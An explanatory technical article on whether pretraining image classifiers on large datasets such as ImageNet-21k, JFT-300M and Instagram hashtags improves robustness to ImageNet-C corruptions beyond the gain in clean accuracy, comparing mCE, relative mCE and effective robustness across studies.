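# Large supervised and weakly supervised pretraining datasets and robustness to image corruptions

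## The pretraining datasets, the corrupted test images and the error scores

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The standard dataset for training and testing them is ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images for testing. Researchers often pretrain a network on a much larger dataset before training it on ImageNet-1k. These networks have higher clean accuracy, meaning they classify more of the unmodified validation images correctly. They also make fewer errors when noise, blur, fog or heavy compression degrades those images.

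That drop in errors may mean that a network that has seen more images withstands degradation better, or only that it has become a better classifier in general and gets more images of every kind right, including degraded ones. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, asked whether more training data makes a network more robust to common image corruptions. Intuitively it should, since more data constrains a network's behavior more tightly, but Orhan treated the size of the effect as an open empirical question.

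### The pretraining datasets

ImageNet-1k is a small part of ImageNet-21k, a larger public dataset. Ridnik, Ben-Baruch and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*, count 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, give about 12.8 million images, so "about 13 million" is a fair approximation. The classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and people labeled the images by hand. Each image has one label, which can be general or specific. Ridnik and colleagues show two pictures of cows, one labeled "cow" and the other "animal". Both labels are correct, but they give a network conflicting targets for similar images. Class sizes are also uneven, and some classes have only one to ten images. When Ridnik and colleagues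 dropped every class with fewer than 500 images, they lost about half of the classes but only 13% of the images.

JFT-300M is an internal Google dataset of 300 million images labeled by an algorithm. According to Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, the algorithm combines web signals, connections between web pages and user feedback. It starts from more than a billion image-label pairs and keeps 375 million of them, or about 1.26 labels per image, across 18,291 classes. Roughly 20% of these labels are wrong. For example, the algorithm can confuse a tortoise with tortoise-shell glasses. Nobody knows how many correct labels are missing, because nobody has labeled the images exhaustively. Class sizes also vary widely. There are more than two million images of flowers but only 131 of train conductors, and over 3,000 classes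 have fewer than 100 images each.

Facebook used Instagram users' hashtags as labels. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) chose a list of hashtags and downloaded public images that carried at least one of them. They merged hashtags with the same meaning, such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos, and trained networks to predict each image's hashtags. Training on labels that nobody has checked is called weak supervision, and this includes training on JFT-300M's automatic labels.

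Mahajan and colleagues built several Instagram datasets, and two of them are easy to mix up:

- A set of about 940 million images (usually rounded to a billion) with about 1,500 hashtags, which they picked because the hashtags match the names of the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes.
- A set of 3.5 billion images with about 17,000 hashtags, which match WordNet nouns in general.

The WSL ("weakly supervised learning") models that Facebook released to the public were trained on the 940-million-image set, according to Facebook Research's project page, *WSL Images*. Hugging Face's documentation page for the same models, *Instagram ResNeXt WSL*, refers to "billions of Instagram images", which fits only the larger set. The released models therefore trained on fewer images than people sometimes assume, but with hashtags chosen to suit the test. On ImageNet-1k, the better-matched hashtags seem to have made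 up for the smaller number of images, since the same network reached a clean accuracy of 84.2% with either set.

Hashtags are messy labels. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) contrasts #cat, which describes what is in the picture, with #repost, which usually has nothing to do with it. Users also leave out most of what an image shows. A few hashtags dominate: in the 17,000-hashtag vocabulary, #fineart appears more than a million times as often as #shirtfront, so Mahajan and colleagues sampled the rarer ones more heavily. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) points out that the share of wrong hashtags is unknown. Mahajan and colleagues could not measure it either, so they added noise of their own. Replacing 10% of the hashtags with random ones lowered accuracy by less than one point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. This suggests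 that moderate noise does little harm at this scale, at least on clean images, the only kind tested. Anyone can browse the pictures on Instagram by hashtag, but outside researchers can't download them in bulk or find out exactly which ones Facebook used.

Pretraining datasets this large may already contain some of the test images. Mahajan and colleagues cite a figure of 1.78% for the share of ImageNet-1k validation images that also appear in JFT-300M, and found 0.30% in their own Instagram data. Counting all the Instagram duplicates as errors would lower their network's accuracy from 84.2% to 83.9%. Pretraining had raised that accuracy by 4.6 points, so duplicates can't account for much of the gain.

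These datasets differ in more than size, which is a bigger problem for the comparisons. JFT-300M has about twenty times as many images as ImageNet-21k, but it also uses automatic labels instead of human ones and has a different list of classes. The Instagram data differs from both in size, labeling method and classes. Only Google and Facebook can train on their own collections, so everyone else has to work with whichever trained networks those companies share.

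### From a pretrained network to an ImageNet-1k classifier

Most of a classifier's layers turn the pixels of an image into a list of numbers, its features. One last layer, the output layer, turns the features into a score for each class. A network fresh from JFT-300M therefore produces 18,291 scores, for classes that are not the ones in the ImageNet-1k test. Turning it into an ImageNet-1k classifier goes as follows:

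1. Train the network on the large dataset, with one output per class or hashtag in that dataset.
2. Throw away the output layer and keep all the other weights.
3. Attach a new output layer with 1,000 outputs, one for each ImageNet-1k class. Mahajan and colleagues start this layer from random values, while Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, start it from zeros.
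4. Continue training the whole network on the ImageNet-1k training images, usually with a much lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights).

The last step is fine-tuning. Mahajan and colleagues used a learning rate 400 times lower than for training from scratch and went through the ImageNet-1k training set 30 times. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned for 20,000 steps of 512 images each, or about eight passes through the data. They also raised the resolution from 224 pixels a side in pretraining to 384, or 480 for their largest network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found higher resolution useful enough that they "fine-tuned" even the networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k itself. A fine-tuned network can therefore differ from an ordinary ImageNet-1k network in resolution and training schedule as well as in pretraining data, so a fair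 comparison has to hold resolution and schedule fixed.

Fine-tuning changes every weight in the network, so it can change what the network learned in pretraining. Linear probing instead trains only the new output layer and leaves the rest fixed. Mahajan and colleagues' network, pretrained on 3.5 billion images, reached 83.6% clean accuracy with linear probing and 84.2% with full fine-tuning. Nearly all of the clean accuracy was therefore available from the pretrained features before training on ImageNet-1k altered them.

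Four families of networks make up most of the evidence:

- **ResNet** is a convolutional network, meaning that it slides small filters across the image, with shortcut ("residual") connections between layers that make very deep versions trainable.
- **ResNeXt** is a ResNet in which each building block runs a set of similar transformations in parallel. The WSL models are ResNeXts with 101 layers, in four sizes from 88 million to 829 million parameters.
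- **BiT**, short for Big Transfer, is Google's set of ResNets with modified normalization layers. The suffix gives the pretraining data: BiT-S for ImageNet-1k, BiT-M for ImageNet-21k and BiT-L for JFT-300M.
- **ViT**, the Vision Transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels a side, and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words.

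In all of these families, more pretraining data has raised clean accuracy, at least for the larger networks. The largest BiT network reaches 81.3% with ImageNet-1k alone, 85.4% with ImageNet-21k and 87.5% with JFT-300M. This complicates comparisons of robustness, because a network that classifies six more clean images in a hundred correctly will probably classify more corrupted images correctly too, even if it is no better at handling the corruption itself.

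### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the usual test for degraded images, which applies 15 synthetic corruptions to the ImageNet-1k validation images. Each corruption has five severities, from barely visible to strong enough to make the image nearly unrecognizable, which gives 75 versions of the validation set. The corruptions fall into four groups. The last column of the table gives the error of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, averaged over the five severities. AlexNet's error on clean images is 43.5%.

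| Group | Corruption | What it imitates | AlexNet's error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Low light | 88.6 |
| Noise | Shot noise | The discrete nature of light | 89.4 |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Bit errors | 92.3 |
| Blur | Defocus blur | An image out of focus | 82.0 |
| Blur | Glass blur | Frosted glass | 82.6 |
| Blur | Motion blur | A camera in quick motion | 78.6 |
| Blur | Zoom blur | A camera rushing toward the object | 79.8 |
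| Weather | Snow | Falling snow | 86.7 |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on the lens | 82.7 |
| Weather | Fog | Fog | 81.9 |
| Weather | Brightness | Changing daylight | 56.5 |
| Digital | Contrast | Lighting conditions and object color | 85.3 |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | Stretching of small regions | 64.6 |
| Digital | Pixelation | Enlarging a low-resolution image | 71.8 |
| Digital | JPEG compression | Lossy file compression | 60.7 |

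The corruptions vary from image to image where possible, so no two images get the same fog. ImageNet-C measures a network's average behavior under ordinary damage that isn't aimed at any particular network. In adversarial tests, an attacker searches for a tiny change that fools a given classifier, so those tests measure the worst case.

Under Hendrycks and Dietterich's rules, a network may train on the ImageNet-1k training set and any other dataset, so pretraining on a billion Instagram photos is allowed. They discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and ask researchers who do to disclose it, because a network trained on those corruptions will look more robust than it is. They provide four extra corruptions, one per group, for tuning methods.

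### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet gets 92.3% of images wrong under impulse noise but only 56.5% under a change of brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this by dividing a network's error by AlexNet's error on the same corruption. Write $E^{f}_{s,c}$ for the share of images that network $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is then

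$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^{f}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}$$

Papers give it as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

An accurate network can have a low mCE and still lose a lot of its accuracy when images degrade. To measure the loss itself, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's clean error first:

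$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{f}_{s,c}-E^{f}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}$$

The average of this over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

Suppose a network's error is exactly 10 points lower than AlexNet's on clean images and under every corruption. Its clean error is 33.5% instead of 43.5%, its error under Gaussian noise is 78.6% instead of 88.6%, and its error under changed brightness is 46.5% instead of 56.5%. Its corruption error is 78.6/88.6, or 88.7%, for Gaussian noise and 46.5/56.5, or 82.3%, for brightness. Averaging all 15 corruption errors gives an mCE of 87.1, a clear improvement on AlexNet's 100. For the relative score, the network's error rises by 78.6 − 33.5 = 45.1 points under Gaussian noise, and AlexNet's rises by 88.6 − 43.5 = 45.1 points. The ratio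 is 100%, as it is for the other 14 corruptions. The network's relative mCE is therefore 100, because corruption raises its error by as many points as AlexNet's, even though it is more accurate.

Something similar happened with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained only on ImageNet-1k. Its clean error is 23.9%, about 20 points below AlexNet's. Its mCE of 76.7 is far better than AlexNet's, but its relative mCE of 105.0 is slightly worse. On average, its error on corrupted images is about 18 points below AlexNet's, a slightly smaller improvement than on clean images. The WSL models, by contrast, have both a lower mCE and a lower relative mCE than a comparable ImageNet-1k network, which is why Orhan's results drew attention to pretraining.

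The relative mCE has its own weaknesses. A network that guesses at random gets 99.9% of images wrong whether they are clean or corrupted, so its error never rises and its relative mCE is a perfect 0 (its mCE would be about 129). A relative mCE is therefore hard to interpret without the clean error. Mild corruptions can also have a large effect on the score, because each network's increase in error is divided by AlexNet's. AlexNet's error rises by only 13.0 points with brightness and 17.2 with JPEG compression, against 45.1 with Gaussian noise, so small differences between networks on the milder corruptions are magnified. SqueezeNet, a compact network slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean images, has a relative corruption error of 229% on JPEG compression alone. Effective robustness is another attempt to adjust for clean accuracy. It compares a network's accuracy on corrupted images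 with what a fit across standard models predicts from its clean accuracy.

Other papers drop the AlexNet baseline and report plain accuracy, averaged over all corruptions and severities. Bhojanapalli and colleagues do this, and plot the result next to accuracy on clean images and on two other test sets. Plain accuracy is probably attractive mainly because it is on the same scale as clean accuracy, so a reader can see how many points a network loses. There is also little reason to prefer AlexNet as the baseline. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do, even an imaginary one that gets everything wrong, in which case the mCE becomes the plain average error.

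Because mCE uses AlexNet as the baseline, though, it can't be read as an error rate or compared with an average accuracy. ResNet-50, for example, has an mCE of 76.7. Multiplying its 15 corruption errors by the AlexNet figures in the table gives an average error of about 61%, so its average accuracy is about 39%, not the 23.3% that subtracting the mCE from 100 would give. No single factor converts one score into the other, because dividing by AlexNet's errors gives the corruptions different weights. Cutting AlexNet's error by 30 points on either brightness or impulse noise would raise average accuracy by 2 points, but the mCE would drop to 96.5 for brightness and only to 97.8 for impulse noise. Two networks can therefore rank in opposite orders by mCE and average accuracy. Converting between the two scores requires a network's error on each of the 15 corruptions, which is missing from papers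 that print only the average.

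## The case that larger datasets give robustness beyond their gain in accuracy

The WSL models make far fewer errors on ImageNet-C than networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone, but they are also more accurate on clean images. The argument for a separate effect of data is that the improvement on corrupted images is too large for the extra clean accuracy to explain. After testing the WSL models, Orhan wrote that their gains on ImageNet-C "far outpace" their gains on the ImageNet validation set, and suggested that ImageNet-C may be a more meaningful measure of progress in image recognition than clean accuracy.

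One possible reason more data would have this effect is that it leaves a network fewer shortcuts. A network trained on 1.3 million images can rely on any detail that separates the classes in those images, such as the fine texture of an animal's coat, even if a little noise or blur would wipe that detail out. Fewer such shortcuts should work across a billion photos from many kinds of cameras. If this is right, two networks with the same architecture but different training data should differ more on corrupted images than on clean ones. Changing the data should also improve robustness more than other changes that raise clean accuracy by the same amount.

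### Orhan's ResNeXt-101 comparison

Orhan tested five ResNeXt-101 networks. One was trained only on ImageNet-1k and comes from torchvision, a standard library of vision models. The other four are the WSL models. In the names, "32x8d" means 32 parallel transformations, each 8 channels wide. The networks get wider further down the table.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | Flip rate |
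|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32x8d, ImageNet-1k only | 79.3 | 66.6 | 91.1 | 46.1 |
| 32x8d WSL | 82.2 | 51.7 | 65.6 | 38.8 |
| 32x16d WSL | 84.2 | 48.8 | 65.0 | 32.7 |
| 32x32d WSL | 85.1 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 29.7 |
| 32x48d WSL | 85.4 | 45.7 | 61.8 | 27.8 |

The flip rate comes from ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C in which an image changes gradually over more than 30 frames. It is how often a network's prediction changes from one frame to the next, as a percentage of AlexNet's rate, so lower is better too.

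The first two networks have the same architecture, and Orhan attributes any difference between them to the training data. Instagram pretraining raised clean accuracy by 2.9 points and cut mCE by 14.9. It cut relative mCE by 25.5, which matters more for this argument because relative mCE subtracts clean error first. Corruption raises the ImageNet-1k network's error about nine tenths as much as AlexNet's, and the WSL network's about two thirds as much.

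The four WSL models share their training data and differ only in width, so comparing them shows how much robustness improves when accuracy rises without a change of data. The widest model's clean accuracy is 3.2 points higher than the narrowest's, a slightly larger gain than the change of data gave, but its mCE is only 6.0 lower and its relative mCE only 3.8 lower. Per point of clean accuracy, mCE fell by 5.1 with the change of data and by 1.9 with added width. This is a rough version of the effective robustness calculation, which uses a fit across many models instead of a single family.

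The raw numbers somewhat exaggerate the contrast with clean images, because mCE is measured relative to AlexNet's error, which averages about 79% over the 15 corruptions. A point of mCE is therefore smaller than a point of ordinary error. If the gains were spread evenly across the corruptions, changing the data would have reduced error by about 12 points on corrupted images (14.9 points of mCE) and 3 on clean ones, while extra width would have reduced it by about 5 (6.0 points of mCE) and 3. Percentage reductions give the same ordering. Changing the data removed 14% of the errors on clean images and 22% of the mCE, while extra width removed 18% and 12%.

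The two ratios may not be directly comparable, because a point of clean accuracy is harder to gain at 85% than at 80%, but this difference seems to favor Orhan's argument. Each increase in width lowered mCE by more per point of clean accuracy than the one before (roughly 1.5, 2.0 and 4.3), although the last figure rests on a gain of only 0.3 points and could easily be off. The change of data started from the lowest clean accuracy, where the ratio should be smallest, and still lowered mCE by 5.1 per point.

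The flip rate doesn't fit the pattern, because adding width stabilized the top prediction more than changing the data did, lowering the rate by 11.0 points rather than 7.3. Orhan's other ImageNet-P score, which tracks changes in the five most likely classes, does fit. It fell by 12.3 with the change in data and by 5.3 with the added width. The case for a special effect of data is stronger for ImageNet-C than for ImageNet-P, though Orhan makes the same claim about both.

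Orhan found the largest gain on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photos, where accuracy rose from 10.2% to 45.4% with the change of training data and to 61.0% with the widest network. This is weak evidence of robustness to corruption. The photos were chosen because an ImageNet-1k classifier had misclassified them, which puts any similar network at a disadvantage.

Orhan also tested the networks on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The ImageNet-1k network classified by shape 25.9% of the time and the matching WSL network 39.1%, compared with 95.9% for people. Relying more on shape could help when noise or blur destroys texture. But it can't fully explain the gain in robustness, because among the WSL models the share stays between 39% and 43% with no steady trend, while mCE falls with each increase in width. Against an adversarial attack that refines its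 change to the image in 10 steps, the narrowest WSL network kept 34.4% accuracy and the ImageNet-1k network kept none. With 50 steps, the WSL network's accuracy fell to 0.1%. Pretraining therefore helps with ordinary corruptions but hardly at all against longer adversarial attacks.

### The weak ImageNet-1k baseline

The torchvision network was a rather poor representative of training on ImageNet-1k. Orhan also lists a second ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet-1k, the 64x4d version, with scores from Hendrycks and Dietterich. It has the same depth and total width as the torchvision network, but uses 64 parallel transformations of width 4 instead of 32 of width 8. Its mCE is 62.2 and its relative mCE is 80.1, against 66.6 and 91.1 for the torchvision network.

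Against this better baseline, the narrowest WSL model's advantage shrinks from 14.9 to 10.5 points of mCE and from 25.5 to 14.5 points of relative mCE. So about 30% of the first gap and over 40% of the second may not have come from pretraining on Instagram images. That two such similar networks differ this much is a good reason to distrust a comparison of any single pair.

The argument still holds after this correction. Orhan gives no clean accuracy for the 64x4d network, but if it matched the torchvision network's 79.3%, the change of data would still lower mCE by 3.6 for each point of clean accuracy gained, nearly twice the reduction from widening the network. The two reductions would be equal only if the 64x4d network's clean accuracy were below 77%, barely better than a ResNet-50's, which seems unlikely. The narrowest WSL model also beats the best earlier result that Orhan lists, an mCE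 of 60.4 and a relative mCE of 75.7 from a 200-layer ResNet trained on images with patches of Gaussian noise added.

A more serious problem is that the matched pair differs in more than the number of images. The WSL network learned from hashtags before it saw any ImageNet-1k labels, and it trained for much longer. A single pass through 940 million images has as many training examples as about 730 passes through ImageNet-1k. Orhan's comparison can't separate the effect of new images from that of more training.

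### Varying dataset size and training length separately

In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) varied the size of the pretraining dataset and the length of training independently. They pretrained a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101x3 (101 layers, three times the usual width) on subsets of ImageNet-21k and JFT-300M. The subsets ranged from 1.28 million images, the size of ImageNet-1k, to 13 million, the size of ImageNet-21k. They trained a network for every pairing of dataset size and training length, which ranged from about 112,000 to 1.12 million steps of 1,024 images each. They then fine-tuned all of the networks on ImageNet-1k in the same way, for 20,000 steps at a resolution of 384 pixels, so differences in fine-tuning can't explain the results.

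They compare each network with a baseline, the network trained on the fewest images for the shortest time, and report the reduction in error as a percentage of the baseline's error. The table gives these reductions on ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 for the ResNet-101x3 trained on ImageNet-21k. ImageNetV2 is a set of new, unmodified photos that other researchers collected by imitating how the original validation set was made. A negative number means that the error was higher than the baseline's.

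| Pretraining steps | ImageNet-C, 1M images | ImageNet-C, 5M | ImageNet-C, 13M | ImageNetV2, 1M images | ImageNetV2, 5M | ImageNetV2, 13M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112,000 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 25.9 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 25.7 |
| 457,000 | 7.2 | 29.5 | 36.1 | 1.9 | 27.6 | 32.6 |
| 1,120,000 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 38.7 | −4.9 | 20.1 | 32.3 |

Djolonga and colleagues summarize the effect of moving from the smallest dataset and shortest training to the largest dataset and longest training as a 20–30% reduction in error across their test sets. The reductions on individual test sets range from 38.7% on ImageNet-C to 14.0% on a video test that counts a prediction as correct only if the network is also right on the neighboring frames.

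Most of the reduction in error on ImageNet-C came from the additional images. With training held at 112,000 steps, increasing the dataset from 1 million to 13 million images removed 25.9% of the error. With the dataset held at 1 million images, training for ten times as many steps removed 0.2% of the error. Longer training alone would not have produced the gain here, which answers part of the objection to Orhan's comparison.

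Long training on a small dataset hurt performance. On the 5-million-image subset, going from 457,000 to 1.12 million steps, or about 220 passes through the data, raised the ImageNet-C error by about 19%. The network trained on the smallest subset made about 900 passes and ended up roughly where it started on ImageNet-C and worse on ImageNetV2. On the full 13 million images, 1.12 million steps is only about 88 passes, and the error kept falling. Djolonga and colleagues think the likely cause is overfitting, meaning that the network fits its particular training images too closely.

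The larger network benefited more from the additional data. The ResNet-101x3's error on ImageNet-C was 8.0% lower than the ResNet-50's with 1 million images and short training, and 28.2% lower with 13 million images and the longest training. The advantage was only 3.1% with 5 million images and the longest training, where overfitting occurred. Djolonga and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to networks with enough capacity.

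The JFT results are for a ResNet-50, according to their caption. Its error on ImageNet-C fell by 30.8% from the smallest dataset and shortest training to the largest and longest, but this shouldn't be compared with the 38.7% reduction for the larger network on ImageNet-21k. Djolonga and colleagues also give the difference between the two networks in every condition, which implies a reduction of about 21% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21k. JFT therefore seems to have helped more at the same number of images, despite its automatic labels. But each percentage is measured against a network trained on 1 million images from the same source, and a worse starting point leaves more room for improvement. Long training on the small JFT subsets did no harm on ImageNet-C. Since the subsets stop at 13 million images, these results don't show what the other 287 million would add.

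A synthetic test by Djolonga and colleagues gives further evidence that data changes how a network behaves. They pasted 614 cut-out objects onto 867 backgrounds, varied each object's size, position and rotation, and compared a network's accuracy in each condition with its own best accuracy. This comparison removes much of the effect of being a better classifier overall. On objects filling about 10% of the picture, a ResNet-50 pretrained on 1.3 million ImageNet-21k images reached 39.7% of its best accuracy, while one pretrained on 13 million reached 53.8%. Position and rotation also mattered less as the dataset grew. The argument predicts this kind of effect, although changes in size, position and rotation aren't corruptions.

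The scaling experiment's eight sets of results don't include clean accuracy. ImageNetV2 is the best available substitute, because its images are unmodified and the 39 models in another part of the paper rank almost exactly the same on it as on the original validation set (a rank correlation of 0.99). If larger datasets improved robustness to corruption beyond their gain in accuracy, the error should fall by a larger percentage on ImageNet-C than on ImageNetV2.

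Larger datasets mostly don't give robustness beyond their gain in accuracy. At 112,000 steps, going from 1 million to 13 million images reduced error by 25.9% on ImageNet-C and 25.7% on ImageNetV2. At 457,000 steps, the same change reduced error by about 31% on both. The reductions diverged only with the longest training, to about 39% on ImageNet-C and 35% on ImageNetV2. For the ResNet-50, going from the smallest dataset and shortest training to the largest and longest reduced error less on ImageNet-C than on ImageNetV2 with ImageNet-21k (about 21% against 26%), and by nearly the same amount with JFT (30.8% against 30.3%). Using the larger network, however, helped more on corrupted images. With 13 million ImageNet-21k images and the longest training, its error was 28.2% lower than the ResNet-50's on ImageNet-C but only 18.0% lower on ImageNetV2. Orhan found close to the opposite, with the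 extra gain on corrupted images coming from data rather than width.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that more pretraining data lowers the error on corrupted images, but much weaker evidence that it does so by more than the gain in accuracy explains. In the conference version of the paper, Djolonga and colleagues write that larger models and datasets improve performance on shifted images disproportionately, with only marginal gains on the ImageNet validation set. The earlier version made that claim only about transfer to new tasks, and both versions also report that robustness scores add little information beyond ImageNet accuracy. A difference in scale might reconcile the experiment with Orhan's result, since the WSL models were pretrained on about 70 times as many images as the largest subset here. The BiT and ViT networks, some of them pretrained on all of JFT-300M, allow a closer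 test of this explanation.

### Later hashtag-pretrained networks

Meta, formerly Facebook, has since trained on more hashtagged photos. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* introduced SWAG, a set of networks pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images with about 27,000 hashtags. The best, a ViT, reaches 88.6% clean accuracy, 3.2 points above the largest WSL model. In *The effectiveness of MAE pre-pretraining for billion-scale pretraining*, Singh, Duval and colleagues (2023) used 3 billion images, but first trained the networks to reconstruct pictures with 75% of their area hidden. Their largest network, with 6.5 billion parameters, reaches 90.1%.

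If the argument from data is right, these networks should do very well on ImageNet-C, but that benchmark isn't among the ten evaluation datasets that Singh and colleagues list. Both papers use ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ReaL. ObjectNet consists of new photos of household objects in odd poses and cluttered rooms, and ReaL is the ordinary validation set with corrected labels. None of the three adds noise, blur or compression to the images.

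More generally, the ObjectNet scores show that accuracy on unusual images can rise much faster than clean accuracy, even without more data. With the same 3 billion images, going from a ViT with 632 million parameters to one with 6.5 billion raised clean accuracy by 0.8 points and ObjectNet accuracy by 5.3, from 72.6% to 77.9%. Adding the reconstruction stage had a similar effect. The smaller ViT scored 0.7 points higher on clean images and 3.1 higher on ObjectNet than the SWAG network of the same size, which had seen slightly more images. A Google ViT pretrained on JFT-3B, a larger relative of JFT-300M with about 3 billion images, has a slightly higher clean accuracy than Singh and colleagues' largest network, at 90.5%, but reaches only 70.5% on ObjectNet. Both were pretrained on about the same number of images, so the 7-point difference on ObjectNet must come from something else, such as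 the kind of images, the model size or the training method.

*Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* acknowledges that private datasets and differences in architecture and training recipe leave researchers comparing whole systems, which doesn't give conclusive results about any one ingredient. Orhan's two 32x8d networks at least share an architecture, unlike the models in most comparisons at this scale.

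## The case that clean accuracy explains most of the gain

Classifiers with higher clean accuracy also do better on almost every other test set, including newly collected photos, video frames and corrupted images. On this view, the WSL models make few errors on ImageNet-C mainly because they are very accurate on clean images, and an improvement counts as robustness only if it exceeds what networks of that accuracy normally achieve. Orhan's comparison can't settle whether this is right, because it doesn't show how much ordinary ImageNet-1k networks improve on corrupted images when their clean accuracy rises by the same amount.

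### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two imaginary classifiers. The first falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test set to 75% on a shifted one, and the second falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust because it loses only 5 points, compared with 14 for the second.

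The size of the drop isn't a fair measure by itself, because the normal drop varies with clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each network with a baseline, β(x), which is the shifted accuracy that standard models with clean accuracy x typically reach. Effective robustness is the difference:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{2}(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{1}(f))$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose standard models with 80% clean accuracy typically reach 68% on the shifted images, and those with 90% typically reach 80%. The classifier that fell from 80% to 75% then has an effective robustness of +7 points, and the one that fell from 90% to 76% has an effective robustness of −4 points.

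To find β, they fit a line to the standard models, meaning networks trained only on ImageNet-1k and without any special attempt at robustness. They fit it to the logits of the accuracies instead of the accuracies themselves:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x))=w\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b,\qquad \mathrm{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the logit, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. This reflects how much harder it is to gain a point when few errors are left, and it keeps the baseline's predictions from exceeding 100%. The logit also suits Taori and colleagues' results better than a straight line through the raw accuracies, which would miss the steeper rise among more accurate models. Each point of clean accuracy comes with about 1.0 point of accuracy on corrupted images between AlexNet and ResNet-50, and about 2.6 points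 between ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B7, a much more accurate convolutional network.

A network can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate on corrupted images than an ordinary one. One ResNet-50 in the testbed, trained on images with strong Gaussian noise, has a clean accuracy of only 64.2%. It gets 39.8% on corrupted images, about 13 points above the trend for networks with that clean accuracy, but an ordinary ResNet-50 gets 41.6%. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much an intervention changes the same network's accuracy on shifted data, and want both measures to be positive.

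### More training data in the testbed of Taori et al.

Taori and colleagues' testbed covers 204 networks under 213 test conditions. They count 78 standard models, 86 with some robustness intervention and 30 trained on substantially more data than ImageNet-1k (these add up to 194, not 204). The conditions include 38 corruptions, but only 20 distinct effects. Eighteen of these effects appear twice, once computed in memory and once from the saved ImageNet-C files, because saving an image as a JPEG can itself change a network's accuracy.

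Taori and colleagues' best-known figures for extra data come from ImageNetV2, which tests a natural distribution shift rather than corruptions. Clean accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² rounds to 1.00). A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes has an effective robustness of 2.1 points there, and the WSL models have about 1.5. EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, which also learned from JFT-300M images, has 1.1, but a ResNet-101 pretrained on JFT-300M has −0.23. They conclude that more diverse training data is the only intervention that helps on several natural shifts, but that the gains are small and inconsistent.

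Taori and colleagues plot their corruption results but do not list each network's effective robustness. It can be calculated with the same method from the accuracies in their appendix, which are averaged over all the corruptions and severities. A logit fit to the roughly 80 standard models listed there has a slope of 1.41, an intercept of −1.85 and an r² of 0.92. The last column below is calculated from this fit, and Taori and colleagues do not report it.

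| Network | Extra data | Clean accuracy (%) | Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 | Accuracy on corruptions (%) | Effective robustness, corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet, 11,000 classes | 76.2 | +2.1 | 47.3 | +2.7 |
| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M | 79.2 | −0.2 | 53.5 | +2.7 |
| WSL 32x8d | Instagram | 82.7 | +1.6 | 60.8 | +2.1 |
| WSL 32x16d | Instagram | 84.2 | +1.5 | 63.2 | +0.9 |
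| WSL 32x32d | Instagram | 85.1 | +1.5 | 64.8 | +0.2 |
| WSL 32x48d | Instagram | 85.4 | +1.3 | 65.5 | 0.0 |
| BiT-M, ResNet-50x1 | ImageNet-21k | 80.4 | −0.6 | 52.2 | −1.2 |
| BiT-M, ResNet-101x1 | ImageNet-21k | 82.5 | −0.4 | 58.3 | 0.0 |
| BiT-M, ResNet-50x3 | ImageNet-21k | 84.2 | −0.8 | 60.2 | −2.0 |
| BiT-M, ResNet-101x3 | ImageNet-21k | 84.8 | −1.4 | 63.4 | −0.4 |
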